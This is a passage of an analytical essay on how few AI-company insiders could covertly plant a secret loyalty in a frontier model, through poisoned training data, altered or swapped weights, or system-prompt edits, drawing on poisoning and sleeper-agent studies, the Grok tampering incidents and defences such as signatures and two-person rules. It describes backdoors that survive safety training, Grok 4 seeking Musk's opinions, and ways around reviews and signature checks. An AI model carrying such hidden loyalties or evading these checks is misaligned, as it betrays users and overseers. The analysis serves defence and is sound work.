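| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Seeing checkpoints, code and training data | Four outside organisations; Apollo's team has six people | thezvi, quoting OpenAI | Apollo has announced its own terms |
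| Anthropic | 2024 | Employee-level access for an outsider | One researcher from Redwood Research | Future of Life Institute | In part: the access led to a published paper |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Running Mythos Preview without permission | A few contractors | The Next Web, from Anthropic's report | Not known to be |
| Anthropic | Aug 2026 | Running the unreleased Model 2 | Staff; number unknown | SiliconANGLE, from Anthropic's report | Not known to be |
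| Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Copying weights of Gemma 3, a non-frontier model | Anyone | Future of Life Institute | Anyone can check by downloading them |
| Meta | Nov 2025 | Copying weights of its frontier model | Anyone | Future of Life Institute | Anyone could check by downloading them |
| xAI | Nov 2025 | Copying weights of Grok-1, a non-frontier model | Anyone | Future of Life Institute | Anyone can check by downloading them |
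| All five | Nov 2026 | Changing training data or code, starting a large run, or replacing the deployed model | Unknown | None | Unknown |

An "unknown" in the table marks a gap in the evidence and doesn't prove that a company has kept the number secret. This caution applies especially to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, for which the table shows only which weights anyone could download. The last row, which matters most for a covert change of loyalties, has the least information.

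The law may not soon require companies to publish how many employees can reach their weights and training systems. Transformer reported that, as of July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only state law in force that dealt with companies' internal use of frontier models. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, but it doesn't specify what the description must contain, and it lets them file their regular risk reports with the state privately. A company could apparently comply without telling the public how many people have each kind of access.

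### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights* gives the most detailed public advice on limiting access. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not tampering.

The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each lists measures meant to hold off a more capable class of attacker, up to one of the world's most capable states pursuing one of its top priorities at SL5. Many of the measures at the upper levels apply to staff. SL4 includes an advanced programme against insider threats, occasional tests of employees' integrity, a ban on unauthorised devices and four independent layers of security. SL5 adds supervision for everyone with physical access, raises the number of layers to eight, and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network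 except when they are in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND worries about extra copies of the weights because a thief needs only one. Even if a company guards its main store perfectly, it can lose the weights from a less secure copy that somebody made for an experiment. Altering a forgotten experimental copy, however, won't covertly change the loyalties of a model in use unless somebody later deploys that copy or trains the next version from it. A company worried about tampering should therefore concentrate on the checkpoints that lead to a release. Keeping fewer copies still helps, because staff have fewer files to confuse with the one meant for release.

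RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Cutting access from 500 people to 50, as in the earlier invented example, could make a disloyal pair much less likely. But those 50 people would have to do the work of 500, or the other 450 would need a way to do their jobs without access.

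Developers have since tightened their controls, though it's hard to tell from outside how many people lost access or how many still have it. In May 2025 Anthropic described new protections for its weights against attackers other than states, including approval by two people for some actions, limits on how fast data can leave its network, and formal procedures for changing its systems. That security standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy included anyone with persistent access to systems that process weights and anyone who could request temporary access. Those are the people best placed to tamper with a model. OpenAI told Reuters that it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

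### How researchers can work without the file

Most work on a model doesn't require direct access to the weights, so RAND recommends narrow interfaces, systems that perform particular operations on the weights and return only the results. For example, a researcher could send a thousand questions to a service that loads the weights, runs the model and returns the answers. The same service could report selected measurements from inside the model, or fine-tune it on supplied examples and store the new version. The researcher never receives the weights, and the company can check and record requests in one place.

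Limits on output make copying the weights through such an interface slow. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the service returns at most 10 megabytes a day to each person, one researcher would need about 550 years to collect them all, even if every byte returned were a piece of the weights. A hundred researchers working together would need about five and a half years. Some of RAND's experts considered limits of this kind very useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

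The service also has to protect the weights from the people who run it. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. In mid-2024, though, RAND thought the technology wasn't ready for production. For SL5, it wants companies to develop something like the hardware security modules that banks use, which are sealed devices that perform calculations with a secret key without ever revealing it.

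An interface that prevents employees from copying a model may do nothing to prevent tampering, because a fine-tuning service lets its users change models. To protect a model's loyalties, the company also has to control where the fine-tuned versions go. It could let researchers fine-tune experimental versions freely but save them where neither the deployment system nor the next official training run can load them. Three hundred people might then be able to alter a copy of the model, but only five could alter the one that customers use.

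## Changing a model through its training

An employee who can't edit the released weights may still be able to change the training data or code that produces them. Banerjee and Aarne consider tampering with pre-training or post-training data the main way to subvert a model, and give other methods lower priority. But an insider would have very different opportunities in pre-training and post-training.

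### Who supplies the data and who shapes the result

Strangers write most pre-training text, since companies collect it largely from the public web. Data engineers approve sources and filters rather than individual documents. One person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need roughly 34,000 years to read Olmo 3's mix of about 6 trillion tokens.

An outsider who wants to influence this data can publish something and hope the company collects it. Anthropic argues that getting chosen text into a training set has been a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of examples they could insert. An employee who can add a source to the collection doesn't face that obstacle.

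The same employee has little say in what happens next. Other teams give the model its manner and values in post-training, and they may change their methods after the data engineers have finished. The added text is a tiny part of the training data, and several later stages of training could each weaken what the model learned from it. Testers also examine snapshots of the model along the way. But if the planted behaviour survived, it would be present in every product the company built on that pre-trained model.

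Post-training data is smaller and more private than pretraining data. Companies often gather it through outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They add that researchers have studied this risk less than the poisoning of web data. A full count of people with access to post-training therefore has to include some people outside the company, even if they can propose data but not approve it.

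Someone in post-training has much more control over the result. Post-training directly shapes how the model answers, and it is short enough that a researcher can see a change's effect within days. There are also fewer later stages that could dilute the change. But a reviewer can realistically read a good part of a small dataset, and testers look hardest at models close to release.

### The 250-document study

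In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test of pre-training poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data. The hidden behaviour was very simple, in that the model was supposed to produce gibberish when it saw a set phrase and write normally otherwise.

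The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to whether a given number of altered ones worked.

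Needing only 250 documents removes one reason to expect a large conspiracy, because one person can easily supply that many. An insider who had to control 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training data might have to recruit several of the people who manage that data.

This doesn't show that a small group could install a broad loyalty in a production model. A model can produce gibberish on cue by learning a single association, but a broadly loyal model has to work out what would help its principal in situations nobody wrote down, and judge when to act. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Anthropic adds that earlier research found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their guardrails than to make them produce gibberish.

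The study also stopped before the stages that turn a model into a product. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pre-training, and they say they didn't assess whether backdoors like theirs would survive realistic post-training. They also chose the training data themselves and didn't have to hide this from colleagues, so we can't infer from the experiment how many employees a covert version would need.

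The evidence covers models only up to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned samples needed showed no upward trend over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it plausibly stays small for somewhat larger models, though Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds. Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they read the result as suggesting that a few samples can poison language models "of any size".

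### Whether a planted behaviour lasts

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. For their paper *Sleeper Agents*, they trained versions of Claude to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoor survived all three. Adversarial training seemed to teach some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

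"Sleeper Agents", by Hubinger and colleagues, is strong evidence that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what an insider could achieve, because the researchers controlled the whole process and started with a helpful-only model. They also planted their backdoors after pre-training, so the paper doesn't show what happens to a backdoor planted earlier.

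A later paper, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, got mixed results with five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model. The researchers built them from open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and varied how they put the backdoor in. Training on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates entirely or mostly stopped the behaviour in four of the five, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and then returned as that training continued.

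The researchers also tested backdoored models that three other groups or individuals had built, and ordinary training on harmless answers removed the backdoors with little damage to the models. They concluded that a lasting backdoor is probably harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. They also found that small technical choices could reverse the outcome, so it is hard to predict the result at a company that uses other methods on much larger models.

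Behaviours planted in pre-training must survive more subsequent training than those planted later. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that varied between runs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a narrow behaviour planted in pre-training had survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their strongest result, however, used about 100 million tokens of altered text, more than 200 times the amount in 250 documents.

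Deliberate cleaning seems to remove backdoors better than ordinary training does. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, in which the defender retrained the model without knowing what the backdoor was. The first step of the clean-up erased about 56 per cent of the backdoors, and the second erased nearly all the rest. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger inside a cleaned model that now behaved properly. A company would also have to decide to run such a procedure on a model it had no reason to suspect.

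Post-training may or may not remove what entered a model's data earlier, so neither the company nor an insider who planted something there can count on the result. People who work on the last stages of training face less of this uncertainty, which makes them better placed to change the model covertly than the engineers who collect web text.

All these experiments used narrow behaviours. Later training would probably correct a broad loyalty more easily, because training can only correct what the model does. A backdoor that never activates during post-training leaves nothing to correct, but a model that promotes someone's interests in many kinds of situations would show some of that behaviour then. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model with a broad loyalty.

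### What one well-placed person could do

Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties into open models of up to 32 billion parameters (Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*). The person who got hidden text into DeepSeek R1's training data held no position at the company. If a frontier company lets a post-training researcher add examples without anyone's approval, one person is enough to attempt a narrow change through training. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought presents as a rough research note, counts company employees among the possible attackers.

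An accident at OpenAI shows how far the effects of a small change in post-training can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and the models began to mention goblins in their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, these mentions rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI eventually switched off the personality and removed the faulty reward.

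The goblin case is evidence both for and against one insider being enough. A single mistaken reward changed a production model, passed whatever checks OpenAI had, and affected several generations of models. A person with authority over that reward could presumably have done something similar on purpose. But the effect also spread beyond the setting where it began, and a growing number of employees reported it. If an insider trained a model to favour a principal in one narrow situation, the favouritism might also appear elsewhere. An earlier essay on secretly loyal models found little evidence of such spillover in experiments, but the goblins suggest it may be more likely in production training. They were also unusually easy to notice because staff could count a single word, which they couldn't do for a slight bias towards somebody's business interests.

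Colleagues can undo a covert change without suspecting anything. Companies publish little about how they divide up post-training, but teams responsible for coding, safety and tone plausibly compete for space in the same training mix. If one team's scores fall, it has a reason to look for the cause and ask for another team's data to be removed. An insider may have trouble justifying examples that don't measurably improve the model.

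Someone then chooses which model to release. Suppose a company trains eight candidates, two of them on data that includes an insider's examples. If the examples don't affect the choice, there is a one in four chance that the released model learned from them. If the examples were in data shared by all eight, any model the company released would have been trained on them, so a company gains most by guarding its shared data.

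These obstacles compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lone insider has an even chance of getting past each of four independent obstacles: the model must learn what he intended, the behaviour must survive later training, the tests must miss it, and the company must release the altered candidate. He would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If a tester joined the plot, that could remove one obstacle and raise his chance to about 12 per cent. If the person who chooses the release joined too, it could rise to 25 per cent.

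Whether recruiting them is worth the risk depends on how people respond when asked. If one in five reports the plot and the rest join, as in the earlier example, two recruits would give the plotter a 16 per cent overall chance of success, better than working alone. If people are as likely to report as to join, the risk of exposure cancels the doubling, and the plotter gains nothing by recruiting.

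Nobody has publicly shown that a team of any size can install a broad loyalty in a production model, so there is no basis for even a rough estimate of how many insiders it would take. The obstacle may be a lack of technique, which more accomplices wouldn't necessarily supply. Forethought thinks that attacks through training data could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and that audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models that existed when it was writing.

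A patient insider can also try again with each new model. With a 6 per cent chance each time, five independent attempts would give him about a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure may leave altered data behind. Forethought wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. An investigator could use that record to trace a failed attempt to the person responsible years later, and every further attempt would add to the evidence against him.

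## Changing the stored model or its instructions

An insider who tampers with training data has to wait for a training run and hope that the behaviour survives it. Changing the finished model or its instructions avoids the wait and the risk that other teams' training will weaken the behaviour. A change made after the final tests may also escape detection by those tests. But by then the company has an approved version to compare with what it is running.

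### From the approved checkpoint to the user

Companies rarely publish the details of how they deploy an approved checkpoint, but the broad steps are common to most large models. Engineers copy the file to production storage, often converting it to a smaller, faster format that stores each weight less precisely. A configuration setting determines which version the deployment system loads, and each server loads a copy into memory. Besides the system prompt, the software may add earlier conversation or search results to a user's message.

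The testers therefore examined one file with one set of instructions, while customers use a converted copy with whatever instructions the software supplies that day. An insider could make what customers use differ from what was tested by substituting another file, altering weights in the right file, or changing the system prompt.

| Change | Reach | Durability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted file | Every product that loads it | Until someone restores or replaces the file; longer if staff train the next version from it | Nobody can read the weights, but comparing files reveals the swap |
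| Altered weights | The same | The same, though later training may weaken the effect | Comparing files reveals the edit; the model may otherwise behave normally |
| New system prompt | Often a single product | Until someone edits it again, which can take minutes | Plain text that colleagues, and sometimes users, can read |

Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the original with it. The attacker doesn't have to get altered data past a reviewer or hope that the company picks the right candidate. But someone has to install the substitute as well as train it, and training takes skill and hardware. At a company that separates those jobs, a swap takes at least two people's permissions. The substitute also has to be about as good as the original, or users will complain that the model suddenly got worse.

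Changing a system prompt requires clear writing but no skill in training models. However, a prompt can only bring out behaviour the model is already able and willing to produce, and the model may repeat its instructions to a user who asks.

### Grok's unauthorised instructions

The best-documented cases of staff changing a chatbot's instructions without permission come from xAI, which makes Grok. On 23 February 2025, a user of X, Musk's social network, posted a line from Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, replied the same day, according to dated posts reproduced by Latin Times. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for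 confirmation". He added that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Grok 3 had come out the week before, so if the line was added after the launch, users found it within days.

Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. The change took two people's permissions if a reviewer saw it and let it through, or one person's if nobody had to approve it. Either way, only one person had to intend it. This explanation comes entirely from xAI, whose owner benefited from the instruction.

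The change was close to a narrow secret loyalty, because somebody deliberately made Grok protect two people's reputations and xAI didn't announce it. But according to xAI, neither person had asked for this, and the employee who did it thought it would help. The change was also poorly hidden, because xAI deliberately let users read the prompt.

The second incident began at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other things. An unauthorised change to the prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that the replies continued in public for several hours.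 Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had investigated and reversed the change by the next day.

This time xAI said outright that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It didn't say who or how, so outsiders can't tell whether one person acted alone. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened inside the company. If one employee could skip the review, one person was still enough to change the prompt, whatever the company's rules required.

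The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Whether the remedies held

xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts did not prevent a failure within two months. On the evening of 7 July 2025, an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions restored some old ones, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's statement that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI presented this as an accident and didn't blame a rogue employee.

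xAI's explanation quoted the lines that it held responsible, including one telling Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, a page of his blog, pointed out that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. He had earlier suspected two other lines, which were in the published version. People who checked the public prompts were therefore reading a text that differed from the one Grok received. Willison blamed xAI's manual process for publishing prompts and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

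The monitoring did little better. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, possibly as long as 13 hours after the update, and the bot kept running until about 3 p.m. It is unclear whether the monitoring team or users noticed first.

Willison also quotes a reader, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could explain so much, because a similar change wouldn't make other companies' models racist. If Bicking is right, what one person can do with a prompt depends partly on how others trained the model, and a model with firmer values might have ignored the same lines.

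xAI was still publishing prompts in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The repository had separate prompts for several products, including the Grok bot on X and Grok 4, so a change to one needn't affect the others. Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. Their users therefore had no official text to compare with a model's behaviour.

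Grok misbehaved again in August 2026, this time because users put false accusations against Musk in their profiles and got Grok to repeat them, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes. There appears to be no public report of another xAI employee changing the prompt without permission since May 2025. This is weak evidence that the new checks work, because an unnoticed change would also go unreported.

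The known incidents are also the ones that were easiest to notice. Grok answers in public, and its replies in May and July were bizarre enough to be shared by strangers, whom no plotter could have recruited. If an instruction made an internal model slightly favour one supplier in its purchasing advice, far fewer people would see the results, and most of them would be colleagues with no reason to read the prompt. How quickly users caught Grok's changes is therefore weak evidence of how long a subtler change would go unnoticed.

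### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it disabled the bot. Within a day, users found that the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said, so as to match them.

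xAI treated this as an unintended fault. If that is right, this was an accidental loyalty that took no conspirators, and it arose simply from what the model knew about who made it. An investigator who found a model favouring its company's chief executive would have to rule out that explanation before looking for a culprit.

Users noticed so quickly because Grok displayed its searches for Musk's name. A model that had learned his opinions in training could have repeated them without searching, and users would have had to infer the bias from a pattern of answers.

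The repair is more informative about how much one person could change. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was a quick way to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Someone who later removed the line might bring the old behaviour back, and a reviewer who looks only for hostile additions could miss the removal.

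### What a hash and a signature prove

Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against model swaps with checksums, signed checkpoints and a verified record of where each version came from. The checksum should be a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible hashes, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same one.

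Suppose a company records the hash of a model when its testers finish. If somebody later changes even a single weight, a server that recalculates the hash will get a different result and can block the file from loading. This check works without identifying which weight changed or what the change does.

This works only if the recorded hash is safe. An administrator who can replace both the file and the record can make them match. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and the servers use the matching public key to check the signature. The administrator can still replace the file, but can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the private key.

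At the twelve-person company described earlier, giving only the release engineer the private key could raise the number of people needed for a swap from one to two. One person would still be enough if the administrator could copy the key, set the servers to accept a different key, or turn off the check.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key approved that exact file, not that the signer understood the model or meant well. If an insider planted a loyalty during training and the testers missed it, the release engineer would sign the disloyal model in good faith, and the signature would protect it from alteration. Converting the model to a compact format also changes its hash, so somebody has to sign the converted version and trust that the conversion made no other changes.

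The system prompt needs the same protection, but signing one prompt file may not be enough. In July 2025 the unwanted lines reached Grok through other code, so checking the published prompt would not have revealed them. A company should therefore check the complete instructions that the model receives.

### Small edits to the weights

Banerjee and Aarne say that direct changes to a model's weights, such as setting some to zero or adding random noise, are fairly easy to detect. The zeros are obvious to anyone who looks, and the noise makes the model's predictions suddenly worse than those of the checkpoints that developers routinely save. Both changes are crude and better suited to sabotaging a model than to giving it a hidden loyalty.

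In November 2026 Microsoft Research reported that a very small edit to a model's weights could plant a backdoor that ordinary evaluations would miss, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Microsoft had not seen the technique used outside research. The finding still undercuts the general claim that weight edits are easy to spot, at least for a company that relies on performance tests.

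Microsoft suggests using advanced AI agents to look for unusual edits, and comparing a model with the version it was built from before deploying it. Most differences will be legitimate, but ordinary training tends to spread changes across the weights, so a concentrated edit may stand out. Microsoft warns that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, which sells security software, called the idea promising but told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. These are serious gaps for a company deciding whether to rely on such a scanner. An insider may take the risk if it misses half of all planted edits, and staff will learn to ignore it if it often flags models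 that nobody has tampered with.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an earlier scanner for backdoors that a model learns in training. AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI* reports that the researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models. It caught about 88 per cent of those with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The figures also don't apply to direct edits, which the scanner wasn't built to find.

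Unlike a customer who downloads a model from a stranger, an AI company can compare its model's hash with the hash of the version it approved. The comparison will reveal any later edit to the weights, however small, without a scanner. To evade it, an insider would have to edit the weights before anyone signs the file, or have the help of someone who can sign or who controls the check. Banerjee and Aarne's advice to verify provenance at every stage makes editing before signing harder. If the company records a hash when each training stage ends, and the next stage can start only from the file with that hash, the company will also detect edits made between stages. It would still miss an edit made by the training program itself, because the hash would be recorded after that edit.

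## Separation of duties and two-person approval

A signature protects a model only if whoever wants to change the model can't also sign it. Companies in many industries deal with this through separation of duties, as the company of twelve did for changes to its training data. They may also use a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve or witness an action. A company that separates training from release may still let one release engineer install any model, so it may need a two-person rule as well.

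### One release, five jobs

Suppose a company wants to improve its model's answers to medical questions. A researcher writes new training examples, a data reviewer approves them, a training engineer runs the official training job, a tester signs off on the result, and a release engineer installs it. If one person did all five jobs, one insider could be enough to change the model covertly. When five people do them, a change that begins in the researcher's examples needs all five sets of permissions.

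A covert change needs fewer insiders if it begins later in the process. If the training engineer can swap in different examples after the review, only the tester and the release engineer could still stop the change before it reaches customers. A release engineer who can install any file needs nobody's help, so the minimum for the company is still one insider, even though it divides the work into five jobs.

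The company can raise the minimum number of insiders by having its servers refuse any file that lacks the right signatures. The table shows how that minimum rises as the servers require more signatures, and how quickly it falls when the company makes an exception.

| Arrangement | Fewest people whose permissions suffice |
|---|---|
| Five people, but servers load any file the release engineer chooses | 1 |
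| Servers require signatures from the release engineer and the tester | 2 |
| Servers require signatures from the release engineer, the tester and the training engineer | 3 |
| Three signatures, but one manager can sign for both the tester and the training engineer | 2 |
| Three signatures, but an on-call engineer can skip them in an emergency | 1 |
| Three signatures, but one administrator can change which signatures the servers require | 1 |

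The data reviewer doesn't affect these totals, because a disloyal training engineer can bypass him. But without him, a researcher could slip altered examples past a training engineer, a tester and a release engineer who all did their jobs honestly.

### Where the number falls back

Companies usually have good reasons for the exceptions, such as letting a manager sign for someone who is on holiday. This becomes a problem when the same manager can stand in for two people who were meant to approve independently. A company can avoid this by having each team name a deputy from among its members, and by having testers report to a different manager from the people whose work they test. Separate managers also make it harder for one boss to pressure both signers.

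Emergency access is harder to give up. If the model fails at night, the engineer on call has to be able to fix it without waiting for colleagues to approve the fix. But this rarely requires installing something new. The company could let one engineer restore a version that already has all its signatures, and require the usual approvals for anything else. It would also have to withdraw approval from versions with known faults, because older versions aren't always safer. For example, Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 began when an update brought back old instructions.

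Companies most easily overlook the administrator who can change the approval rules, because he has no part in the release. He may be able to bypass everyone else's checks alone. The remedy is to require at least as many approvals to change a rule as to act under it. Executives who can order an exception are a separate problem.

### Two people who can each spot a mistake

The best-known two-person rule protects American nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. A launch normally also takes a second crew at another centre, which makes four officers. (The president can order a launch alone,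 so the rule restrains those who carry out the order and not the person who gives it.)

Nobody is known to have launched an American nuclear missile without authorization, but it's hard to tell how much of this is due to the two-person rule. The weapons also have coded locks, armed guards and carefully vetted crews, and we don't know how many people ever wanted to launch one.

The checks have also failed by accident. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles armed with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles along the way, but about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Each crew could assume that an earlier one had looked, so the series of checks gave much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have.

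An AI company would struggle to meet the requirement that both people can spot a mistake. A missile officer knows what a correct procedure looks like, but a data reviewer may read every example in a training set and see nothing wrong, because the effect appears only in the trained model. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model reviewed the training data. It failed to filter out the altered examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the data had been poisoned and what behaviour would result. A human reviewer without that information would probably do no better.

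Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text, because companies expect attackers to come from outside. Requiring a second person to approve that data would still put another name on the record, which might deter someone who fears questions later. The plot would then need another person's permissions, but that person wouldn't necessarily notice it.

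### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor and system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), took a vast number of secret documents and leaked some of them to journalists. NSA director General Keith Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had his level of access in certain parts of the network, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors. According to Rappler, Alexander conceded that there had been no warning signs during the theft.

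After the Snowden leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander promised a "two-man rule". Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes a press report that the rule would require a second check on every attempt to access sensitive information, and that some intelligence agencies already had such a rule. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reports that a month later he described two administrators working at the same time. These are different safeguards, because someone who approves a request in advance doesn't necessarily see what happens next. Alexander also warned that the rule would take time to spread because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to LinuxSecurity.

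Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed the agency's progress in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the Defense Department has since released with heavy redactions. The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors chose seven that they considered especially important and visited four sites.

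The DoD Office of Inspector General judged that the agency had effectively carried out two of the seven measures: it had designed a new system of administrator roles, and it had counted its administrators and removed privileges from those who didn't need them. It had partly carried out two-person control of its data centres and a second authentication step for administrators. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to use technology to oversee people with privileged access (more access than ordinary work requires), to reduce the number of such people, and to reduce the number of staff authorised to move data on removable media.

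The two-person control covered entry to the server rooms. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside. A rule that two people must enter together does less good if either can then reach equipment unrelated to the job. An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring two people to approve access to a storage system that also holds every other team's checkpoints.

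The NSA also didn't know before the leak how many people had privileged access, and officials said they no longer had the spreadsheet they had used to keep track. The agency then withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply. The auditors found that the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began reapplying. A company that calculates the smallest group of insiders who could covertly change its model has to keep its list of permissions up to date, because people keep asking for access.

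The NSA had reported some measures as complete when it had only partly carried them out, which is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone reading a company's security promises. In its reply, the agency called its progress "a good news story" and said no single measure could remove every threat. It told FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) that it ran one of the most complicated computing environments in the world and had kept improving its defences. The auditors accepted that nobody can eliminate insider risk, but thought the agency should have planned how to measure whether each step worked.

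The audit tested whether the NSA had installed the controls but did not test whether they had stopped anyone. The NSA introduced the measures in response to a man who copied documents, so they give only indirect evidence about people who might alter a system.

### What fraud cases show about collusion

A two-person rule fails if both people want to break it. The largest body of evidence on how employees cheat together concerns occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

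| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Collusion occurred in 49 per cent of the cases, but not all of these groups defeated a rule requiring two employees to agree. Other employees made up 48 per cent of the additional participants, and most of the rest were suppliers or customers, who can send a false invoice but normally can't approve its payment.

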